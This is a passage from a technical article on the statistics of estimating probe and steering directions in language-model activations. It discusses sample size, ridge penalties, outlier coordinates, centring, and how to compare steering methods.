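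They also report that detection fell to chance when they removed the mean-shift direction, and they conclude that this one component dominates the signal. For linear probes, the drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023) which implies that when the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including the squared and logistic losses, gives every example the same prediction. Removing the mean difference makes the class means equal, so a linear probe has to fail afterwards. In the two-dimensional example, removing the mean difference leaves only the vertical coordinate, which is useless on its own, even though the discriminant outperforms the mean difference only because it also uses that coordinate.

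## Sample size, regularisation and overfitting

Most of the calculations so far assumed unlimited data. Real data sets often have a few hundred examples, while each activation has several thousand coordinates. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates that vary independently within each class with variance 1, and the true class means are 4 apart. The best possible probe points along the difference between the true class means and has an AUROC of 0.998 and an error rate of 2.3%.

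### Why small samples are separable

Suppose we have 100 examples of each class. To estimate the within-class covariance, we subtract the class mean from each activation, which leaves 200 deviations. The deviations in each class add up to zero, so they span at most 198 dimensions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 3,898 dimensions, although the true variance there is 1. The estimated covariance matrix is therefore singular (it has no inverse).

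The same shortage of examples explains why a linear probe can fit even random labels. Along any of those 3,898 directions, the positive training examples all have the same coordinate as each other, and so do the negatives. The two coordinates almost always differ along at least one of these directions, if only by chance, and any such direction separates the training set perfectly.

Even the mean difference, which doesn't use the covariance, can separate training activations that were labelled at random. The true difference is then zero and the estimate is pure noise, but in this example the noise has a length of about 9. Because each activation helped determine its own class mean, the training classes lie about 9 standard deviations apart along the estimate. The AUROC is practically 1 on the training data and 0.5 on new data.

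### The error of the mean difference

The average of n₁ independent activations with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/n₁. The errors in the two class means are independent, so their covariances add up, and the estimate v has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). Its expected squared error is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, which is the trace of that matrix:

E‖v − Δμ‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

In thousands of dimensions, with no single direction dominating the noise, the error is nearly at right angles to Δμ. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

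cos(v, Δμ) ≈ ‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the same factor as the cost of having to estimate the means. For the example, it gives:

| Examples per class | Expected squared error | Cosine with truth | Angle | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.9 | 0.40 | 66° | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 36° | 0.99 |
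| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 13° | 0.997 |

With 100 examples per class, the estimate still detects the concept fairly well, but only 16% of its squared length lies along the true difference. The rest points in a random direction. When we steer with the estimate, this part at best causes some of the side effects we are willing to accept without contributing to the intended change.

The formula depends on the total variance rather than the number of coordinates. If activations had variance 1 in 100 directions and almost none elsewhere, 100 examples per class would give a cosine of 0.94. A low effective dimension reduces the expected squared error only if it comes with a lower total variance.

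The LLaMA model that Sadeghi and Becker study has 4,096 dimensions and an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per dimension, so its total within-class variance is only about 41. With roughly 500 reviews per class, the error in the difference of means has a typical length of 0.4, while the activations have a length of about 10. If the true difference had a length of 1, its cosine with the estimate would be 0.93.

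Good pairing also helps. If the members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9, as in the two-dimensional example, 100 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.81.

We can check how noisy an estimate of v is, without knowing the true direction, by estimating v separately on two halves of the data. The two estimates have independent errors, so the cosine between them is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. Gao and colleagues use the same approximation for logistic probes. A cosine of 0.5 between the two estimates therefore suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the direction that unlimited data would give. A confound would appear in both halves, so this test can't detect it.

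### When a principal component finds nothing

The first principal component needs a minimum amount of data before it contains any information about the concept. The standard way to calculate this minimum is the spiked covariance model, in which the data have equal noise variance s² in every direction and extra variance θs² along one. When the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n are both large, the cosine between the sample component and the true direction tends to zero if θ ≤ √(d/n). Above that threshold,

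cos² ≈ (1 − d/(nθ²)) / (1 + d/(nθ)).

In the example, the differences between unmatched pairs have noise variance 2 in every direction, and the concept adds 4² = 16 to the uncentred second moment, so θ is 16/2 = 8. The threshold is then 4,096/8², or 64 pairs. With 64 pairs of pure noise, the largest variance along any direction in the sample is about 162, even though the true variance is 2 in every direction. A concept that adds only 16 does not stand out from this chance variation.

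| Pairs | Cosine of mean difference | Cosine of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.33 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

If the concept moved activations by 2 instead of 4, the threshold would be sixteen times as high, at 1,024 pairs, far more than the 5 to 128 that Zou and colleagues usually use. With 1,024 pairs, the mean difference already has a cosine of 0.58. If the noise is not equal in every direction, even unlimited data may not help, as with the nuisance axis in the two-dimensional example.

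### Discriminant analysis with more variables than observations

Linear discriminant analysis has to estimate the covariance as well as the means, and with too few examples this can make it no better than guessing. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proves this for two Gaussian classes. The classes share a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay between fixed positive limits, and their means are at least a Mahalanobis distance c apart. When the covariance estimate has no inverse, the paper uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and leaves the other directions at zero. If the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples, the discriminant's worst-case error rate tends to 50%.

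The proof assumes that the true covariance is the identity. The pseudoinverse confines the probe to the directions in which the sample varied, and these form a random subspace that contains little of the true mean difference Δμ. In the case with 100 examples per class, this subspace has 198 of the 4,096 dimensions and contains about 5% of the squared length of Δμ. The probe's AUROC is about 0.60, compared with 0.87 for the plain mean difference.

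*Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that the argument for this result relies on the low rank of the pseudoinverse and does not cover invertible covariance estimates. Adding a tiny multiple of the identity makes the estimate invertible. As that multiple shrinks, the probe tends to the part of the mean difference outside the sampled subspace, as Sadeghi and Becker show. In the example, that part contains 95% of the squared length of Δμ and has an AUROC of 0.87, so a negligible penalty recovers nearly all the lost performance.

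The unpenalised discriminant also does badly when there are only slightly more examples than dimensions. The covariance estimate then has an inverse, but some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies the noise. With 4,200 examples in total, Dobriban and Wager's formula gives an error rate of 39% for the discriminant here and 3.6% for the mean difference. The discriminant with a near-zero penalty has an error rate of 22% with only 200 examples, which is lower than the unpenalised discriminant's with 4,200.

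An identity covariance is the hardest case for the discriminant, because there are no correlations to correct for. Dobriban and Wager also simulated 500 examples in 500 dimensions with correlated neighbouring coordinates. The unpenalised discriminant did poorly there too, but when the correlations were strong, a small penalty gave good results, and ignoring the correlations would have done worse.

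### The independence rule

Bickel and Levina's own alternative is the independence rule, also known as naive Bayes. It keeps the variance of each coordinate but sets all the correlations to zero, so the weight on coordinate j is

wⱼ = (difference of means)ⱼ / (variance)ⱼ.

Bickel and Levina (2004) prove that the worst-case error rate of naive Bayes, which ignores correlations between dimensions, tends to Φ(−c√K/(1 + K)) if the number of examples grows faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, c is the smallest Mahalanobis distance between the class means in the problems considered, and K is the largest ratio in those problems of the biggest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For c = 4, the limit is 2.3% if K is 1, 12.5% if K is 10 and 24% if K is 30. They suggest that K is roughly 30 for a set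 of leukaemia gene data.

The guarantee also assumes that the class means are small in all but the leading coordinates, so that a shrunken estimate can recover them. Without such an assumption, the noise from thousands of estimated means accumulates. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) reports that in that case the independence rule does no better than guessing unless the signal is extremely strong. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* addresses this by first selecting promising coordinates and then applying the rule only to those.

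Selecting coordinates makes sense for gene data if most genes have nothing to do with the disease. A concept direction in a language model may be spread over all the coordinates, so dropping most of them could lose much of it. The independence rule also ignores correlations between coordinates, and the discriminant is useful because it corrects for them. In the two-dimensional example, the independence rule gives the vertical coordinate zero weight, so its AUROC is 0.75, the same as for the mean difference, while the discriminant reaches 0.88.

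### Shrinkage, ridge penalties and fewer dimensions

Covariance shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix. The ridge penalty in Sadeghi and Becker's regularised family does this by giving weight λ/(λ + τ) to a round covariance, which has equal variance in every direction. Here τ is the average within-class variance. At λ = 0.001τ, 99.9% of the weight is on the estimated covariance, and at λ = 1,000τ nearly all of it is on the round one. The penalty changes small variances proportionally more than large ones, which the sample estimates fairly well.

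Cross-validation is a common way to choose the penalty. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict detection rates for 500 concepts from their 5,376-dimensional vectors. It chooses among 25 penalties between 0.01 and 100 million by an inner three-fold cross-validation, and uses an outer five-fold one to measure performance on concepts not used in that choice. The chosen penalty was about 15 million in every outer fold, and the predictions explained 44% of the variance in detection rates among held-out concepts. A penalty's size can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the vectors, but a grid that stopped at 1,000 would have missed this one.

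Another option is to reduce the dimension before fitting. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) projects activations onto 64 principal components and trains probes to tell rhetorical questions from real ones. With 3,200 training examples, logistic and maximum-margin probes reached AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 and clearly beat the mean difference. With 384 examples from another data set, they beat it only slightly. We would expect this if fitting a covariance correction needs more data, but the two data sets also differ in length and source.

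Keeping only the directions with the most variance can lose information about the concept when the concept's direction isn't among them. Reducing the two-dimensional example to its first principal component would lower the best achievable AUROC from 0.88 to 0.61. A ridge penalty shrinks the weight on low-variance directions instead of removing them.

### Probes that depend on low-variance directions

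Overfitting usually shows up as poor accuracy on new data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a probe that was accurate on new data, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the model.

They study regression probes for a continuous target f. The coordinates of the activations along their principal components are uncorrelated in the sample, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. If z is the centred coordinate along component v, the weight on that component minimises Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

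w = cov(z, f) / (σᵥ² + λ/n),

where σᵥ² is the variance along v. (Their λ multiplies a penalty on the summed error, which explains the division by n.)

Now suppose that a component has no real relationship with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with f still has a typical size of σᵥσ_f/√n. Without a penalty, dividing by σᵥ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead. For 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1, the typical weights on an irrelevant component are:

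| Standard deviation along component | No penalty | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

The weight vector of an unpenalised probe can lie mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. The same is true of discriminant analysis, because least squares on yes-or-no labels gives the discriminant direction.

Emneby and colleagues test this in two models. The first is a four-layer transformer trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that switches between three unobserved states. To predict well, the transformer has to track the probability of each state. They can calculate these probabilities exactly, as well as the correct prediction for any set of them. They fit probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there is no sampling error. They then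 change an activation until the probe's output matches a chosen set of probabilities, and measure how far the transformer's prediction is from the correct one.

The second test uses Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", and the probe's input is the layer-8 activation at the end of the name. A direction is tested by replacing the component of one person's activation along it with the component from another person's. If the model uses that direction, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance between the predicted decade and the second person's.

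The comparison method is Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns directions by gradient descent on the results of such interventions, regardless of how well the directions decode the target. The reported ridge regression results use the penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

| | Variance along direction | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small transformer:** no penalty | 0.00000001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
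| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 9.7 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| **Llama-2-7B:** no penalty | 0.02 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 8.3 | 6.4 | 0° |

For Llama, a loss of 13.7 equals the loss with no intervention. In the small transformer, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, so the angle given is the larger of the two angles between the planes. The closeness of ridge and DAS is the more interesting result, because each ridge direction was fitted only to decode the target, and interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

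Held-out error revealed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on the training split to 0.38 on the held-out split, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The unpenalised probe's increase looks like ordinary overfitting. With 6,400 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, the textbook formula for least squares predicts a held-out error of about 0.39 from a training error of 0.05. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe had almost no effect on the output, but its held-out error was 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe, so choosing by held-out error would have selected it over the ridge probe.

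The interventions only use values that occur naturally, since extreme values might activate pathways the model never normally uses. This makes it hard for a low-variance direction to change the output. In Llama, the activations vary over 13 times less along the unpenalised direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping two people's values changes the activations much less. Steering can use any strength, and this test doesn't measure the effect of larger changes. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe and found no direction that changed the output, but that search used the same kind of swap, so it has the same limitation.

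A larger penalty isn't always better. In Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as the penalty grew, then away from it. Emneby and colleagues note that with a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, which for yes-or-no labels is the mean difference. They add that a high-variance direction unrelated to the target then gets zero weight, but this is true only when the covariance is known exactly. The first principal component in Llama has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 examples its covariance with birth year has a standard error of about 1.8. The covariance along the best ridge direction can't be above 2. Noise from a single component could therefore be about as large as the whole signal, which may be why the largest penalties did worse.

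The evidence comes from one small transformer and one attribute in one language model, Llama, where even the best directions only about halved the intervention loss. The theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes use logistic regression on labels. The theory shows why an unpenalised probe is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that a penalised probe finds the directions the model uses.

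### Choosing the penalty by accuracy or by effect

RAPTOR, the logistic probe of Gao and colleagues, chooses its penalty by accuracy on a validation set, separately for each model, layer and concept. They tested it on six models and six data sets. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the average test accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% |
| xRFM, a non-linear method | 86.4% |
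| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 84.9% |
| Logistic regression with a fixed penalty | 83.6% |
| Mean difference | 82.7% |

The fixed penalty was 1 divided by the number of training examples, equivalent to the setting Herbster and colleagues used. This can be much too small, and a probe trained with a poorly chosen penalty can do worse than the mean difference, which requires no training. On the Common data set, the fixed-penalty probe did worse than the mean difference at the best layer in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the mean difference reached 70.2%, the fixed-penalty probe 67.4% and RAPTOR 73.5%.

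Gao and colleagues also measured how stable each direction was by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the data, refitting the probe and averaging the cosines between the resulting directions. RAPTOR's median score was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty, and the mean difference was more stable than either on average. But any two of these runs share 80% of their examples, and so most of their noise. Even a mean difference computed from random labels has an expected score of about 0.8. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 100 examples per class, the score would be 0.83, even though each direction has a cosine of only 0.37 with the true direction. Comparing directions fitted to two separate halves of the data would be a more informative test.

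A validation set measures how well a direction detects the concept, so a penalty chosen on it may be wrong for steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, the best penalties were τ to 3τ for detection and 10τ to 316τ for steering. Gao and colleagues tested steering with more than the probe's own score, using a language model to judge 300 continuations of film prompts. They found that RAPTOR steered sentiment more strongly than Gaussian Concept Subspace, with similar text quality, but did not compare it with the mean difference or with other penalties.

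Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the regularisation penalty by how well the resulting direction works in interventions. This requires running the model for every candidate penalty and knowing what output each intervention should produce. The right output is harder to specify for a concept like honesty than for a birth year. The examples used to choose the penalty should be separate from those used to report the final result. Emneby and colleagues used the same data for both, so their reported losses for ridge regression may be slightly too low. They leave testing this method on logistic probes to future work.

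## Uneven variance, outlier dimensions and centring

The 4,096-coordinate example in the previous section gave every coordinate the same variance. Real activations are much less even. Much of their variance can lie in a few directions, and a few coordinates have values thousands of times larger than the rest. The activations also share a large offset from the origin. These properties affect some estimators more than others.

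### The measured shape of activations

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors for two random words have an average cosine similarity close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. This property, called anisotropy, means that activations point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high average cosine to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In the last layer of XLNet, another early model, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they dropped the five coordinates that contributed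 most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models they tested.

Later models have even more extreme values, but at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed LLaMA-2-7B short sentences and found at most four huge values among the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA-2-13B they occurred only at the first token. They differ from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of them in a coordinate with massive activations.

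Massive activations hardly vary with the text, but the model's performance depends on them. Setting the four values to zero at layer 2 of LLaMA-2-7B cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. By contrast, Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet with little effect on predictions. The difference may be due to depth, since few later computations can depend on a value in the last layer.

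*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is the attention or feed-forward half of a layer) add them to the residual stream, and a few late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The values are therefore present throughout the middle layers, where most probing and steering happens.

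Current models differ widely in the size of these values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 versions of recent open models on the same 5,000 texts. The table gives some of their results. The median is over the coordinates of the activation that contains the largest value.

| Model | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 |
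| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 |

Model size is a poor guide, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are about equally large but differ by a factor of 18. Chen and colleagues report massive activations in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison, using the usual definition (above 100 and about 1,000 times the median). However, the medians they list would put two of those 20 models below the required ratio.

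Replacing the standard optimiser, Adam, can prevent massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers this way. Changing the architecture does not always work. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answer developed the outlier inside that channel.

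Large values can dominate the variance too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components were needed to explain a given share of the variance at each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few were needed to explain even 95% of it. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number fell gradually with depth. The sharp drop in the first three model families coincided with outlier values. Outliers reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

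The low figure for Llama may reflect the tokens Li and Subramani sampled, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani took activations at words within sentences. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special marker before the text, so the first token is not a word, whereas Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no marker and a word can come first.

### The shared mean

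Suppose we move every activation in the two-dimensional example up by 10. Both class means move by the same amount, so the mean difference is still (2, 0). The direction from linear discriminant analysis doesn't change either, because it depends only on the mean difference and deviations from the class means.

The average of the positive class alone becomes (1, 10), which is 84 degrees from the concept axis. The average of the negative class is (−1, 10), and the cosine between the two is 0.98. Steering towards the concept with one average and away from it with the other would therefore add almost the same vector.

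Principal component analysis of the raw activations has the same problem if it skips centring. The shared mean adds 100 to the vertical entry of the second moment, and the top component ends up 88 degrees from the concept axis. Centring reduces this to 50 degrees, but no further, because the nuisance feature still accounts for most of the variance. (Centring paired differences is a different operation, and it removes the concept's average effect.)

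A regression probe needs a free intercept to absorb the shared mean. Li and Subramani's ridge formula for their probes has neither an intercept nor centring, so the shared mean can affect the probes' weights.

### Mean-centring as a steering method

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) tests mean subtraction for behaviours with no obvious opposite. The method averages the activations over examples of the behaviour, then subtracts the average over text similar to the model's training data.

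Their clearest illustration compares steering vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL by listing the vocabulary words whose output vectors have the largest inner products with each one. Without centring, the top five words are the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list starts with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list includes "victorious" and "triumph".

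They also tested steering in three settings:

- **Toxic comments.** GPT-2 Small continued the first half of toxic comments. A centred vector from 500 "loving" texts gave the most positive and least toxic continuations of all the methods they tried, including the same vector without centring.
- **Story genres.** Centred vectors made GPT-2 Small use more words typical of the target genre and fewer typical of the original one. The comparison was only with unsteered text, so it doesn't show how much centring contributed.
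- **Simple tasks.** Vectors averaged from worked examples were meant to make GPT-J-6B perform one of six tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J. Anisotropy did not predict which layers would benefit, although Jorgensen and colleagues had suspected that centring helps most where anisotropy is strongest. They measured much less anisotropy in Llama-2 than in GPT-J. For Llama-2 they show only an example continuation, so the size of the benefit in newer models is uncertain.

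A shared offset may hurt steering partly because each block first rescales its input to a fixed length. Adding a long offset makes the activation longer without adding any of the concept, so rescaling shrinks everything else, including the part that represents the concept.

### One coordinate with a large variance

Centring cannot remove the effect of a high-variance coordinate. In the 4,096-coordinate example, with class means 4 apart and 100 examples per class, suppose one coordinate is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. The table compares the estimators with and without this outlier. The first principal component is computed from 100 unmatched pairs without centring.

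| Estimator | Cosine with truth, no outlier | Cosine, with outlier | AUROC, no outlier | AUROC, with outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| First principal component | 0.24 | about 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference divided by each variance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The mean difference has a sampling error of about 14 in the outlier coordinate, which is enough to ruin it as a detector. That coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, so the error adds about 1,400 to the standard deviation of the score, while the average scores of the two classes are only 16 apart. The first principal component is the outlier coordinate itself, and more data wouldn't help, because the differences have a variance of 20,000 along that coordinate and a second moment of only 18 along the concept.

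Dividing by the variances turns the error of 14 into 0.0014, so the outlier stops mattering. This is whitening that ignores correlations. It works here because 200 examples are enough to estimate one coordinate's variance to within about 10%, though far too few to estimate the full covariance matrix.

The damage to steering is milder. The unscaled mean difference still moves activations by the full class gap along the concept. It also adds a stray shift of about 14 in the outlier coordinate, but this is only a seventh of that coordinate's normal standard deviation, so it may well have little effect on the model. If we scale the vector to a fixed length, however, the stray component takes up two thirds of the squared length and leaves less for the concept.

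### Cosines between directions

An outlier coordinate can also make unrelated directions look alike. Take the vectors (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), where the third coordinate is the outlier. Their inner product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9. Without the third coordinate, the cosine is 0. If the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), with a cosine of about 0.01.

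Timkey and van Schijndel found the same effect in real activations. When they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer and recomputed the cosines between pairs of tokens, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. A high cosine between two estimates of a concept direction is therefore more convincing if it stays high without the few largest coordinates.

Large cosines between concepts can come from co-occurrence as well as from outliers. Many facial attributes occur together, and an attribute's mean difference includes whatever accompanies it. For 39 facial attributes in the image model DINOv2, Zaigrajew and colleagues took each attribute's highest cosine with any other. The average was 0.82 for mean differences and 0.17 for the weights of a linear support vector machine. Removing an attribute's mean difference also lowered accuracy at telling men from women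 by about 15 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for the support vector machine. This suggests that much of the overlap comes from attributes, such as beards, that are more common in one sex.

### Standardising each coordinate

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation sⱼ, so that all coordinates have the same variance before we fit a probe. A heavily penalised probe then converges to the standardised mean difference, Δμⱼ/sⱼ. Dividing each weight by sⱼ again, to apply the probe to raw activations, gives

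wⱼ ∝ Δμⱼ/sⱼ².

This is the mean difference divided by each coordinate's variance. Like the independence rule of Bickel and Levina, it ignores correlations between coordinates. It can also point in a very different direction from the plain mean difference. Suppose the concept moves two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 each, and their variances are 1 and 100. The mean difference is (1, 1), while the standardised probe converges to about (1, 0.01), which is 44 degrees away. The standardised probe detects the concept better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.56, but its direction leaves out nearly all of the concept's effect on the second coordinate.

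For steering, we need to treat the standardised mean difference as a displacement and multiply it by sⱼ, which gives back (1, 1). Software that standardises and then returns weights for raw activations, such as RAPTOR, uses the conversion for a probe, so increasing its penalty doesn't lead to the usual steering vector. Without a penalty, standardising makes no difference to a least-squares probe with a unique solution, because the weights adjust to the new scale.

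Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by measuring how well the cosines between words matched human judgements of similarity. Standardising was the most reliable, and improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean was often enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated because of their variance.

### Scale differences between models

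Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance τ of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge penalty chosen for one model therefore will not suit the other. A penalty of λ = 1 is about 100τ in Llama but at most 0.00025τ in Gemma.

The same problem affects steering strengths. The square root of τ is 0.1 in Llama and between about 63 and 84 in Gemma, so a push of length 5 is 50 typical standard deviations in Llama and less than a tenth of one in Gemma.

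Sadeghi and Becker scaled the push to the length of the activation, but still needed strengths ten times smaller in Gemma. They point to Gemma's much longer activations, but the scaling should already account for those. Outlier coordinates could explain the difference. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 has a length of 12.8. If one coordinate rises to 100, the length becomes about 101, so the same relative strength gives a push about eight times as long, although the other coordinates haven't changed.

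τ is an average, so outliers can distort it too. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of a million and the rest have variances of about 1, τ is about 245. A penalty of τ then swamps the differences among the ordinary coordinates, and the resulting probe is close to the mean difference with the outlier removed. The median variance would describe a typical coordinate better.

### What to leave out, and what that loses

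Leaving out the first token is the simplest protection against massive activations. If one of 100 positive examples is a LLaMA-2-7B activation with a value of 2,600 in one coordinate, it adds 26 to the mean difference in that coordinate, over six times the length of the true difference in the 4,096-coordinate example. When activations are averaged over a passage, the first token adds 52 to the average for a 50-token passage but only 26 for a 100-token one, so if the classes differ in length, the mean difference will partly reflect length.

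Excluding the first token loses nothing useful for most concepts. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activation contains no information about the rest of the text. Steering there would also have little effect, since adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 2,600 turns it by about 0.1 degrees. But when the first token is the whole example, as with single words, excluding it discards the example. Putting a start marker before the text avoids this.

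Excluding punctuation is riskier, because Marks and Tegmark found some of the strongest evidence of truth at the full stop after a statement. That full stop doesn't have a massive activation in LLaMA-2-13B, the model they used to choose the position, but the first full stop does in LLaMA-2-7B. A researcher could instead exclude only the tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long, or put another sentence before every statement so that the added sentence's full stop gets the massive activation.

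Another correction is to remove the top principal components, but one of them may be the concept direction itself. Zou and colleagues use a template that is meant to make the first component capture the concept. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the results depended heavily on how many components they removed.

Setting an outlier coordinate to zero is safer in the estimated direction than in the model's activations. Changing the direction only stops a probe from using that coordinate, or a steering vector from changing it. Setting massive activations to zero in the model removes values that later layers depend on, as the collapse of LLaMA-2-7B showed.

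## Which directions steer best: the experiments

To compare steering directions fairly, researchers have to push equally hard along each of them. They have defined "equally hard" in several ways, and which direction steers best can depend on the definition.

### Making the pushes comparable

The simplest scaling rule is to give every vector the same length. Marks and Tegmark instead equalise the gap between classes, as measured with each probe, and Sadeghi and Becker equalise the side effect on neutral text.

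Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Take a direction whose cosine with the mean difference is c, and suppose it can be r times as long as the mean difference before it causes the same side effect. Its steering effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is then:

| Rule | Relative effect | c = 0.4, r = 1.4 | c = 0.9, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
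| Equal length | c | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Equal class gap | c² | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Equal side effect | rc | 0.56 | 1.17 |

The class-gap rule gives c² because it multiplies the vector's length by c, and the component along the mean difference is c times that new length. Depending on the rule, the direction with a cosine of 0.4 has about a sixth to a half of the mean difference's effect. The direction with a cosine of 0.9 has a smaller effect than the mean difference under the first two rules and a larger one under the third.

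Measuring steering strength in standard deviations, as in *Inference-Time Intervention*, can favour the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 2.3 along the mean difference and 1.3 along the discriminant, so the same strength moves activations 1.7 times as far along the mean difference. Tuning the strength separately for each direction would remove this advantage.

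Researchers can also compare methods without choosing a single strength, by plotting each method's steering effect against its side effects over a range of strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, following the AxBench benchmark's set-up. A language model judges how clearly each reply expresses the target concept, and other tests measure the damage to fluency, general abilities and safety. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing larger side effects.

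Yang and colleagues also found that trained interventions tended to have better trade-offs than training-free methods such as the mean difference and principal components. But their trained group includes both linear probes and vectors optimised directly to make the model produce the desired text, so this result doesn't show that a linear probe steers better than the mean difference.

### The early results

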